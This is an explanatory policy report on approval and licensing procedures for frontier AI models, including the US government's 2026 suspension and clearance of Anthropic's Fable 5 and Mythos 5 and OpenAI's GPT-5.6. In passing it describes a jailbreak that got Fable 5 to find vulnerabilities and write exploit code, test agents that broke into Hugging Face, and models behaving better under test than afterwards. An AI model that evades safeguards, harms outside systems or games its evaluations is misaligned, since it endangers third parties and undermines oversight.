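# Regulatory approval procedures for frontier AI training and release

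## What it means to require approval

An approval procedure for frontier AI is a legal process under which a developer may not train, use or release certain AI models until a public authority gives permission. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Laws and proposals define the threshold differently, often by the amount of computation used to develop the model. Governments already require approval in other industries. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the construction and then the operation of reactors.

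Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed AI licensing to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then outlined an independent body that would license companies to deploy the most sophisticated general-purpose models. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes these and several rival schemes, which differ over what activity needs a licence, who must hold it and which models it covers. The US government began to block and clear particular models in 2026, without an established procedure for doing so.

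### One model from plan to update

It helps to have a model in mind. Call it Tern, and call the company that builds it Marlow; both are invented.

Before training a model, Marlow's engineers settle on a design, a body of training data and a quantity of computation, and they reserve the data centre. Nothing dangerous exists yet, but a government can already step in. It can ask for notice of the training run (the computation that produces the model), ask for an assessment of the risks, or forbid the run until it has agreed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presents these as successive steps. Companies would first notify the government, later submit a safety case for the run, and perhaps eventually need permission in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A safety case is a structured argument, backed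 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear industry has long had to produce them.

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, works out this early stage in more detail, borrowing mainly from the FAA. Under his scheme, Marlow would apply to a hypothetical federal agency for a "Training Authorization" by filing Tern's design and data, a timetable for the run, estimates of Tern's capabilities at successive points in training, the safety measures in force during the run, and proof that the data centre can resist theft.

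Training then takes months. The computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, first on a broad mass of text and then on narrower material that shapes how Tern behaves. Marlow saves intermediate copies and can test each one. An inspector could compare the results with the estimates in the application and order a pause if Tern turned out more capable than Marlow had predicted. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies it has, for practical purposes, the model. A model can therefore be stolen or leaked before its developer releases it, which is one reason *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a licence to deploy might not be enough and that a licence to develop could be a useful addition.

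The next stage is internal use, which may begin before training ends. Marlow's staff use Tern to write code, run experiments and help design its successor before any customer has used it. A procedure would miss this stage if its only gate, meaning a point the developer may not pass without approval, were at public release. Adding a gate before internal use would not fully solve the problem, because a company can use a model internally without telling anyone. Salvador ranks such unsanctioned use among the main difficulties for his own scheme.

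Marlow next makes a limited release, letting a few dozen chosen firms and outside testers use Tern under contract. It can still cut any of them off. General release can take two forms. Marlow may offer access through a website or a programming interface (an API), keeping Tern on computers it controls and can switch off. Or it may publish the weights, after which anyone can copy and alter them and Marlow cannot recall them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) therefore treats training, the opening of API access, and the release of weights as three separate gates.

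Tern keeps changing after that. Marlow corrects faults and trains it further, while customers adapt it to their own purposes or connect it to software that lets it act. Any of these changes can alter what Tern can do or how easily someone can misuse it. If every change needed new approval, Marlow could not fix a security flaw without waiting for an official, but if none did, Marlow could get a low-risk model approved and gradually turn it into a different one. Guha and colleagues describe the problem as deciding when an update is so substantial that the developer must apply again. The analogy with medicines helps little here, because an approved molecule stays the same.

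### Approval and its neighbours

Only some of these interventions amount to approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before some later activity, such as releasing a product, and then uses the data from those tests to decide whether the firm may go ahead with all or part of that activity. The required tests and the licence that depends on them reinforce each other. The power to refuse approval gives the regulator strong influence over how firms test, because it can decline to count a test done badly, and the tests give it grounds for refusing.

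The pairing also changes how firms behave. The regulator will probably set a higher bar for release than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would have. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the regime's cost to those experiments and little to the agency's decision. A drug company that expects to bring more products to the same officials also has good reason to maintain a good relationship with them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt how well all this carries over to AI, but the definition does not depend on whether it does.

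Several other instruments resemble approval and lack one or both of its elements. Applied to Tern, they come out as follows.

| Instrument | What Marlow must do | What could keep Tern from release |
|---|---|---|
| Notification or registration | Tell the government about Tern | Nothing, once Marlow has filed |
| Mandatory testing | Run the tests and report the results | Nothing, even if the results are bad |
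| Audit | Let an auditor check Tern against a standard | A failed audit, but only if another rule attaches that penalty |
| Liability | Pay for harm that a court attributes to Marlow | Marlow's own fear of the bill |
| Recall | Withdraw Tern on order | Nothing; the order comes after release |
| Approval | Test, apply and wait | The regulator's refusal |

The term a statute uses doesn't reliably show which row applies. American law speaks of "registering" a pesticide, but the Environmental Protection Agency evaluates each one in detail and weighs its costs against its benefits before agreeing, so the registration is in effect a licence. Guha and colleagues therefore distinguish the two by how much they demand of the regulator and the regulated. Registration is little more than a formality, while a licence typically requires officials to review and deliberate before the activity can go ahead.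 Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in 2023 and no longer in force, imposed the lighter kind of burden. It required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but gave the government no veto over what they did next. The European Union's AI Act requires that, before a high-risk system enters the market, it be assessed for conformity with set standards. Carpenter and Ezell cite the Act as an example of how a law can control entry without approval regulation.

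Salvador argues that a regulator able to force a product off the market controls its release in practice, and so is in effect an approval regulator, but the early history of drug law is evidence against this. From 1906 the US government could inspect medicines already on sale and remove them, but it could not veto new ones. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. FDA inspectors recovered the remaining 234 gallons or so, but by then more than a hundred people had died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, since the power to remove medicines had not led Massengill to seek approval first. Recall is an even weaker substitute for approval when model weights have been published, because there is no stock to recover.

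A government can use these instruments together. In the United States, a drug maker needs approval, submits to inspections afterwards, reports injuries, sometimes runs further trials, and can be sued or ordered to take the drug off the market. A government could apply the same combination to Tern.

### Two kinds of error

A regulator with a veto can approve a model that turns out to be dangerous. It can also refuse a safe one, or delay approval until much of the benefit is lost. Both errors do harm, but the harm from approving a dangerous model is easier to see than the harm from refusing or delaying a safe one.

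Officials whom the public judges by visible disasters have a reason to lean towards refusal that has nothing to do with the merits of the model before them. If the regulator approves Tern and someone uses it to break into a hospital's computers, there is a victim, probably a record of what Tern did, and an official whose signature is on the approval. But if Tern is harmless and the regulator holds it back for a year, the people it would have helped do not know who they are. It is also hard to prove that the refusal was a mistake, because the best proof would be a year of uneventful use, which the refusal prevented. Marlow will protest, but it would do so whether or not Tern was harmless, so its protests are weak evidence that the regulator was wrong.

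Even correct refusals are hard to recognise without evidence from elsewhere. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, turned down the application for thalidomide in the early 1960s. We can be sure she was right mainly because other countries allowed the drug and saw the birth defects it caused. Similarly, if a model comparable to Tern were on sale abroad or from a competitor, its record might show that refusing Tern was needless. The asymmetry is also limited because some bad approvals may stay hidden for a long time, for instance where the harm is slight and spread across many people, or where thieves copy the weights and say nothing.

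### Vetoes, terms and fallbacks

A veto here means only the power to stop a proposal, not the power to impose another in its place. Suppose Marlow applies to publish Tern's weights. A regulator with only a veto can refuse, but it cannot order Marlow to offer Tern to vetted customers through an API instead. It can say that it would accept such a plan, and Marlow may well propose it, since it would rather sell something than nothing. A regulator with the power to dictate terms would write the restriction into the permission. Actual procedures tend to mix the two powers. In Salvador's scheme, the agency lists the requirements a model must meet before deployment and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one, but nobody can compel the developer to release anything.

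The value of a veto depends on the fallback outcome, which is what happens if the two sides never agree. Under an approval rule, the usual fallback is that the model stays unreleased, so delay works against the developer. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, delay worked against the regulator, because a manufacturer could start selling if the FDA did not refuse within 60 days. A veto holder's acceptance set is all the proposals it likes at least as well as the fallback, so changing the fallback changes the set, even if nobody's opinion of the model has changed.

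Conditional approval is permission that holds only while the developer keeps to stated limits, maintains certain safeguards or completes further tests. An emergency order is a fast, temporary order to stop or restrict a model already in training or use. The government has to act first to issue one, whereas under approval the developer has to act first. An override is a power, held by a court, a minister or anyone else outside the regulator, to reverse the regulator's approval or refusal.

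A government can approve the model, Tern, or license the company, Marlow. The FAA does both in aviation, with a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for the manufacture of copies. Drug regulators focus more on the drug than on the firm. For AI, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed in 2023 that dominant technology platforms should need a licence to operate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the company is the better unit to regulate because techniques for building models change too quickly for any definition of the model to last. With a company licence, Marlow would not have to apply again for each model, but every dispute would have higher stakes because the regulator could stop everything Marlow makes by withdrawing the licence.

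Anyone who drafts an approval procedure has to settle six questions, and the case of Tern gives each of them a definite shape.

- Who applies? It could be Marlow, or it could be the firm that builds a product on top of Tern. In drug regulation the applicant is the "sponsor", which need not be the company that discovered the molecule.
- For what: the training run, internal use, a limited release, a general one, or next month's update?
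- On what evidence, and who runs the tests?
- By when must the regulator answer, and what happens to Tern if it does not?
- With what conditions, and for how long do they bind?
- Subject to whose review, and can the reviewer overturn an approval as well as a refusal?

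## How the US government blocked and cleared models in 2026

In 2026 the US government decided these questions one model at a time and published few of its answers. Although Congress had passed no licensing law for AI, between the spring and early July officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to one model, forced it to withdraw two others, and later let those two return. They also kept a new OpenAI model in restricted preview until they agreed to a general launch.

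### A refusal without a rule

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in early April and stressed that the model's hacking ability called for a phased release. It gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive security work, under Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to admit more companies, the White House refused, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a commentary from early May, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal standing to refuse, and noted that nobody knew what would have happened if Anthropic had gone ahead. He also wondered whether the refusal was about security at all, because the European Union was pressing for access for its own important firms at the time.

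The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested models and had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It could not refuse a release, and a bad test result had no consequences for the developer. When other officials refused a release, they cited no test. Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, combines testing with the power to refuse a release.

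### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

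The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not before the public launch, and the order sets no waiting period between the two releases. The order also has no provision for what happens if officials object to what they find. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would apparently fall outside the definition.

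Section 3(c) of the order is a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, accordingly describes the scheme as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. But the disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by statute. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

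### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release. They raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its plans, according to reporting by The Information relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

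At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government put its order in writing but gave its evidence orally, so accounts of the notice differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, describes a letter without specific details of the security concern and verbal evidence of a flaw in Fable's safeguards. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, confirms that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic had to apply for a licence "until further notice" and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

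Lutnick's order concerned foreign nationals only, yet Americans lost the models too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out most of the legal machinery:

1. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of certain technology. Its regulations cover intangible technology as well as physical goods.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule therefore depends on who the recipient is, and not only on whether anything crosses a border.
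3. The bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement binds at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would need. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
4. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.
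5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, and the order was already in force. It therefore switched both models off for everyone.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that cutting off individual logins would not have been enough, because many firms had built Claude into tools that automatically forward requests, including those from foreign staff.

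It is doubtful that export law reaches that far. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the easiest thing to control, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on them would have shut out only foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the problem. Some outputs might also count as controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build cyberattack tools. Remote use is much harder to call an export. The rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog still treated it as an open question whether a company exports anything by answering a prompt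 from abroad.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after he imposed them. Anthropic restored general access on 1 July, so customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days. Reports use both figures for the length of the shutdown. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 sooner, after a partial clearance on 26 June.

### The security case and the terms of return

The government gave its reasons piecemeal, and they differed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to help make a cyberweapon work. Another official told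 Axios, in remarks quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The difference mattered a good deal because Anthropic could repair a safeguard but could do little to speed up work on government networks.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It said Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

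That is good evidence that the reported examples gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which someone might have taken further with Fable 5 than with a less capable model. It also comes from the company with the most to gain. Anthropic had some outside support. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

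On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for his legal authority, the technical evaluation and the review process, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

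The government's dispute with Anthropic made the motive for the June order harder to judge. In February, after the company sought to bar the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation and an appeals court upheld another. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as a vindication of his own break with the company. None of this proves that Lutnick acted out of spite, but he had stated no standard and given no reasons, so outsiders had little basis for telling a security decision from a reprisal.

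Lutnick cleared the models in stages. On 26 June he lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a new letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Four days later he lifted the requirement altogether. Both times he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", an export-control term for the danger that technology reaches people who should not have it. Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in the second letter: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

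Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests to the model. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary coding. Anthropic accepted this inconvenience to its customers to fix something it considered minor, largely because both models would have stayed off the market without an agreement. Formally, the government could only withhold a licence, but it still obtained changes to the product and promises about later ones.

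None of the published changes concerned nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted on 30 June that it was unclear what Anthropic had done specifically about foreign nationals. This fits Transformer's view that officials wanted Fable 5 unavailable to everyone and used export law because it was available. A more charitable reading is possible, since stronger safeguards also make the model less useful to a hostile foreigner who obtains an account.

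### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 to the public. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman had told his staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed until more agencies had signed off, a step Lutnick had not taken with his own order against Anthropic.

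On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, twelve days after the preview began.

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. It complied, but told officials that it did not prefer this arrangement for the long term. The request went well beyond the text of Executive Order 14409, under which developers and officials choose trusted partners together and officials have no say over when everyone else gets the model. The voluntary framework did not yet exist, since the agencies had until 1 August to finish it.

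### The unpublished framework

An official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked in a letter for the framework to be published. Their main complaint was that the White House had previewed it with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A small developer might therefore not know whether the rules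 covered its next model, while its largest competitors had been briefed on them. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*, and it seems not to have been published since.

Little has been published about what officials did with models released after GPT-5.6. By September companies were competing to join the trusted-partner programme, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that outsiders were struggling to understand it. CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried in Spanish as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). In December officials met with the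 six companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and auditing, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a model launched on schedule after July, the public cannot tell whether officials reviewed it and were satisfied or never reviewed it.

### Was this licensing?

The administration's answer is section 3(c), which states that the order creates no licensing requirement. A White House spokesperson, asked about the dealings with AI companies in June, spoke of collaborating with them on shared approaches. Lutnick was less careful when he lifted the controls, writing on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

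The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The think tank sees the order against Anthropic as a threat behind every later request, because developers know they might face similar action if they decline a voluntary review. It infers this from the sequence of events rather than from any admission by OpenAI. The inference is reasonable, since Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6. The think tank's claim that the export order contradicts section 3(c) is weaker, because Commerce acted under the 2018 Act, which the disclaimer does not affect.

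Most of the critics do not oppose a government veto. Transformer grants that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that this decision was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic itself said, on the night of the shutdown, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. It regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at the problem. It worries that officials exercising discretion in secret could add one political party's national committee to the list of trusted partners and leave out the other's, or hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor launch.

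"De facto licensing" seems a fair name for officials' power over release in June and July, but it fits the testing less well. The government came closest to tying a decision to test results in late June, when CAISI tested Fable 5's new safeguards before the model returned. Even then, Anthropic had no published pass mark to aim for.

Secrecy about methods does not explain that omission. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while the government kept how it assessed products classified. She asks whether a developer could find out what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, the reasons for a decision and where to challenge it. The table checks the public record for similar information, and for how a model can return to the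 market.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None stated in the order | None published; officials approved customers one by one | A cyber threshold, set by a classified process |
| Deadline | None; the controls ran "until further notice" | None published; Altman hoped for a couple of weeks | Up to 30 days of access, with no stated result when they end |
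| Written reasons | None on 12 June; brief references to diversion risks on lifting | None published | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
| Route back to market | A licence application on paper; in practice, talks, a new classifier and commitments | Talks, until officials agreed to a general launch | None; the order has no provision for removing a model |
| Appeal | None reported; Anthropic negotiated | No formal decision to appeal against | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |

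## Deciding whether to require approval at all

In 2026 US officials gained a working veto over model releases before Congress had decided whether anyone should have one. The case for creating such a veto deliberately rests on four premises. Some harms from AI cannot be undone, so a government has to act before they happen. The developer knows more about its model than the public does. People who never chose to use the model bear part of the harm. And a company will produce evidence of safety far more readily if it needs that evidence to sell the product. All four are at least partly true, but they support requiring approval much more strongly in some cases than in others.

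### Testing the premises

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step. Similarly, a pathogen made with a model's help would keep spreading after the model went offline. Much other harm is easier to stop. If a hosted model writes insecure code, its developer can correct or withdraw the model, and a court can award compensation. Delaying approval can also do permanent harm, because a patient may die before a useful model reaches her doctor. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to require approval before some releases, but not before all of them.

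Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they don't know everything. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, complains that companies racing one another keep their trade-offs between safety and capability secret and ask the public to trust them. Yet outsiders, reportedly at Amazon, found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Requiring developers to apply for approval does not by itself close the gap in knowledge. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator could still decide without the information it needs. It might see only some of a laboratory's tests, or see them all when the tests miss the dangerous behaviour. It might approve a model and never see the modified version, or not know that the laboratory exists. They contrast this with banking, where US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and collected hundreds of indicators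 on each large bank every quarter.

AI developers' tests have already harmed outsiders. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes incidents during tests at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, some of which reached other organisations' systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that bears only its own losses will take too many risks with other people's property. But this does not favour approval in particular, because making the developer pay for the damage would also correct the incentive, provided that it could pay.

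The fourth and most distinctive premise is that a regulator has more leverage before a product is on the market than after. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits the law professor Amy Kapczynski with the observation that we did not know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Large technology firms can budget for fines, but not for being unable to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

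Market access gives a regulator this leverage only over companies that need the market. A developer that can profit from using a model internally, or from selling it abroad, has less to lose from a refusal. The regulator also has to know what evidence to ask for, and the comparison with drugs is weaker on this point.

### Where the drug model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell examined whether frontier AI meets the conditions that let approval work for medicines. They found the product hard to define, as the case of Tern illustrated, which weakens the statistical evidence as well as the law. Officials can pool data from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but an incident involving one customised version of a model may be poor evidence about another.

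The harms are also hard to list. Toxicologists know to look for liver damage, can measure it and can estimate how often it will lead to a transplant. Officials cannot name everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, and they cannot estimate the probability of much of what they can name. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards.

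An ordinary medicine mainly harms the people who take it, whereas damage from a model could spread between computer systems and across borders. A country with a strict regulator would still be exposed to models from a country with a lax one, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement on minimum rules matters far more for AI than for medicines.

Finally, some of the risk arises before release. An abandoned drug can sit safely on a shelf, but someone can steal an unreleased model. A model can also do damage while it is being tested, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Requiring approval only at public launch would have come too late to prevent that break-in.

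Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, though they insist this does not prove it impossible. They regard the most serious obstacles as the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But very large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, and the cost of these runs may keep the number of developers manageable. A government could also start with registration and reporting, and use what it learned to decide whether a veto was feasible. Drug regulation developed in roughly this way over most of a century. Countries did not compete to weaken their drug rules during that time, and Europe, which began with laxer approval than the United States, later moved towards the American standard.

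*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of the same argument, adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. If so, a government could try an approval requirement and learn from it whether or not it keeps it. But gradual learning assumes that early mistakes are survivable, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. American drug law advanced after the Massengill poisonings, but a government cannot sensibly plan to learn from an engineered pandemic. Regulators also have the least experience testing for the harms that most justify approval.

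The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications, where a regulator can ask whether a product does its job safely, but may be unworkable for the general-purpose models those applications are built on. For those models, it suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

### The costs of a gate

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering whether to make developers prove advanced models safe before release, as drug companies must. Opponents responded by citing the FDA's delays in approving drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay estimates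 that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delays in general cause tens of thousands per decade.

Both figures need caution. The essay cites no study for either, and they are hard to reconcile, since thousands of deaths a year from beta-blocker delays alone would add up to tens of thousands in a decade. It also gives no estimate of the lives that the FDA's caution saved. Its figure of 10 to 15 years to develop a drug covers everything from discovery to registration, including research and trials that a careful company would carry out anyway. Despite these objections, the essay is right that people die while regulators deliberate.

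A delay of weeks can matter in AI, where a model may be out of date within a year or so. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, argued in an essay excerpted by Willison (2026) that laboratories earn their margins in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay reduces the money that pays for the model. He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only a hundred approved customers.

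A delay usually harms the public less than the developer. A patient waiting for the only effective drug has no substitute, but someone waiting for a new model can normally use the previous one. The June order, for instance, did not cover Anthropic's older models. The user loses only the new model's improvement over the old one, and only while the delay lasts. This argument weakens as the gap between generations grows, and it hardly applies to a hospital whose attackers already have the better model.

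Approval could also entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a postponed launch. The AI Now Institute, which favours stronger regulation, concedes that drug approval has hindered competition and that officials still move back and forth between the FDA and the industry. Drug companies' fees also fund the FDA's reviews. Any developer that asks for such a system therefore attracts suspicion. The Monexus' *Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Architecture of AI Gatekeeping* (2026), a hostile account from a minor outlet, reports that when Anthropic's chief executive lobbied for an FDA-style agency, critics saw an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

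The size of this cost depends on whom the rule covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its models. Compliance staff would be a small expense by comparison, and a high threshold would exempt start-ups. The company most at risk is one about to cross the threshold and challenge the leaders. Approval is also easier to run when there are few developers, according to Carpenter and Ezell's analysis, so a regulator might come to prefer a market with few competitors.

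Political retaliation is a more serious objection after the events of June. Castro points out in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would have looked quite different if the government could easily have held up all of the company's new models. He also compares models to publications, and American law has long rejected a general requirement that publications get government permission. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an AI regulator to punish companies that the government dislikes. But it concedes that a regime set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons, allow appeals and answer to legislators, and that the regime the White House improvised did little or none of this.

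That concession matters because the government blocked models without any approval law. Without a statute, the government still has that power, and companies have to guess what would satisfy it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the administration itself did not know.

Castro's argument about retaliation still applies to a badly drafted statute. To stop Fable 5, Lutnick had to sign an order, and Congress and the press could ask him about it. Under a standing approval requirement, an official who wanted to hurt a company could leave its application undecided. A statute meets Castro's objection only if it makes a failure to decide as visible, and as open to challenge, as an order.

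Opponents also warn that American companies would have to wait for approval while foreign ones did not. A government can apply the same rule to every model sold in its territory, as it does with medicines, so foreign developers would gain no advantage with American customers, though they might elsewhere. The rule could not keep a determined criminal from downloading capable weights published abroad, as Castro says. How much this matters depends on the danger. If a foreign model with open weights will match the American one in six months, refusing approval delays access to that capability by six months, which could be enough time to repair vulnerable software. If such a model is already available, refusal achieves almost nothing. The argument is weaker against rules on training accidents and stolen weights, because keeping an American model secure is useful whatever other countries do.

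### Liability, disclosure, audits and restraint

Approval has to do better than the other ways of pursuing the same ends. The table sets them against the four premises.

| | Does it act before the harm? | Who learns what? | Does it protect outsiders? | What does failure cost the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes, if the gate comes early enough | The regulator sees required tests | Yes, if the tests cover their risks | Access to the market |
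| Liability | Only by deterrence | A court sees evidence afterwards | Up to what the company can pay | Damages |
| Company-wide disclosure duties | Only by giving warning | Officials or the public learn about models and internal practices | Indirectly | A penalty for failing to disclose |
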